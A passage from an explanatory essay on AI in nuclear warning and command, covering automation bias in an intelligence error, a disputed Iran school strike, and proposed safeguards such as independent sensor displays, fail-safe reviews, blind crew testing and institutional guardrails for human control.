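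Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias but concedes that no outsider knows exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. Ordinary carelessness would also explain it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming program at Stanford, told Keating there were always bad intelligence officers who never questioned where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

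In the ship case, as in the earlier false alarms, people caught the error before anyone did anything irreversible. They had time to go back to the report, but a president facing a missile launched from a submarine would not have that time.

AI could also weaken a nuclear warning system without being part of it. Under NORAD's old rules, as Bruce Blair described them, a false intelligence report could have made a single sensor error look confirmed. If the same AI model had helped produce both the report and the sensor error, the two mistakes would not be independent.

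Evidence from conventional war is harder to interpret. Agahi and Keating both connect AI with the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, and Keating says the likely cause was outdated data. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. If the data were out of date, a person relying on them could have approved the same target without AI.

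### Making human control effective

*AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a November article in the Arms Control Association's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, argues that countries need cooperative agreements to turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. The history of false alarms supports some possible safeguards better than others.

An independent sensor check has the best record, because direct lines bypassed NORAD's faulty equipment in 1979 and 1980. With AI, this would mean giving officers the sensor readings on a display that does not run through the AI system, even if the AI's summary is easier to read. The readings also have to be simple enough to understand in a minute or two, or officers will go back to the summary.

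More time to decide would help at least as much, but AI can supply only a little of it. Marsh estimates that the computers' evaluation and NORAD's assessment together took only a minute. AI might save most of that minute, but it cannot shorten the wait for a missile to rise into a radar beam. Kimball warns that faster processing also permits a faster pace of operations, which could endanger human oversight of both plans and decisions. If the pace did increase, the saved minute would be lost. Keeping missile submarines away from the other side's coasts would gain much more time, and so would a policy of waiting for confirmed explosions.

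The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to hold fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. It thinks AI undermines some assumptions of earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Reviewers would first have to find out where AI is in use, which may be difficult in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that American officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards.

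Independent review is important here because official reports can leave out failures, as the report on the radars facing Cuba in 1962 left out their false warnings. But an independent review is not enough if nobody has to act on it. The Air Force accepted NORAD's computers despite GAO's criticism of them.

Testing could fill part of the biggest gap in the record, the lack of evidence about whether people recognize real attacks. An exercise could give crews a mix of correct and incorrect AI assessments, without telling them which were which, and count how often they accepted incorrect ones and rejected correct ones. If crews rejected 300 incorrect assessments in a row, they would probably accept fewer than 1 percent of such assessments under the same conditions. The exercise would also need a separate set of simulated attacks to show that crews were not simply rejecting everything.

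No exercise reproduces the fear of a real crisis, so such a result would be a best case. The tests would also have to run on equipment not connected to the live displays, to avoid a repeat of November 1979.

Slovic and Lin want institutional guardrails that protect leaders "from their worst impulses, even when AI pressures them to act." This goes beyond the other proposals, which mostly try to give the president accurate information. Such guardrails would also help when that information is wrong, because a second person with the power to refuse might ask for the evidence. But that person would need time to examine it and a source other than the president's screen.
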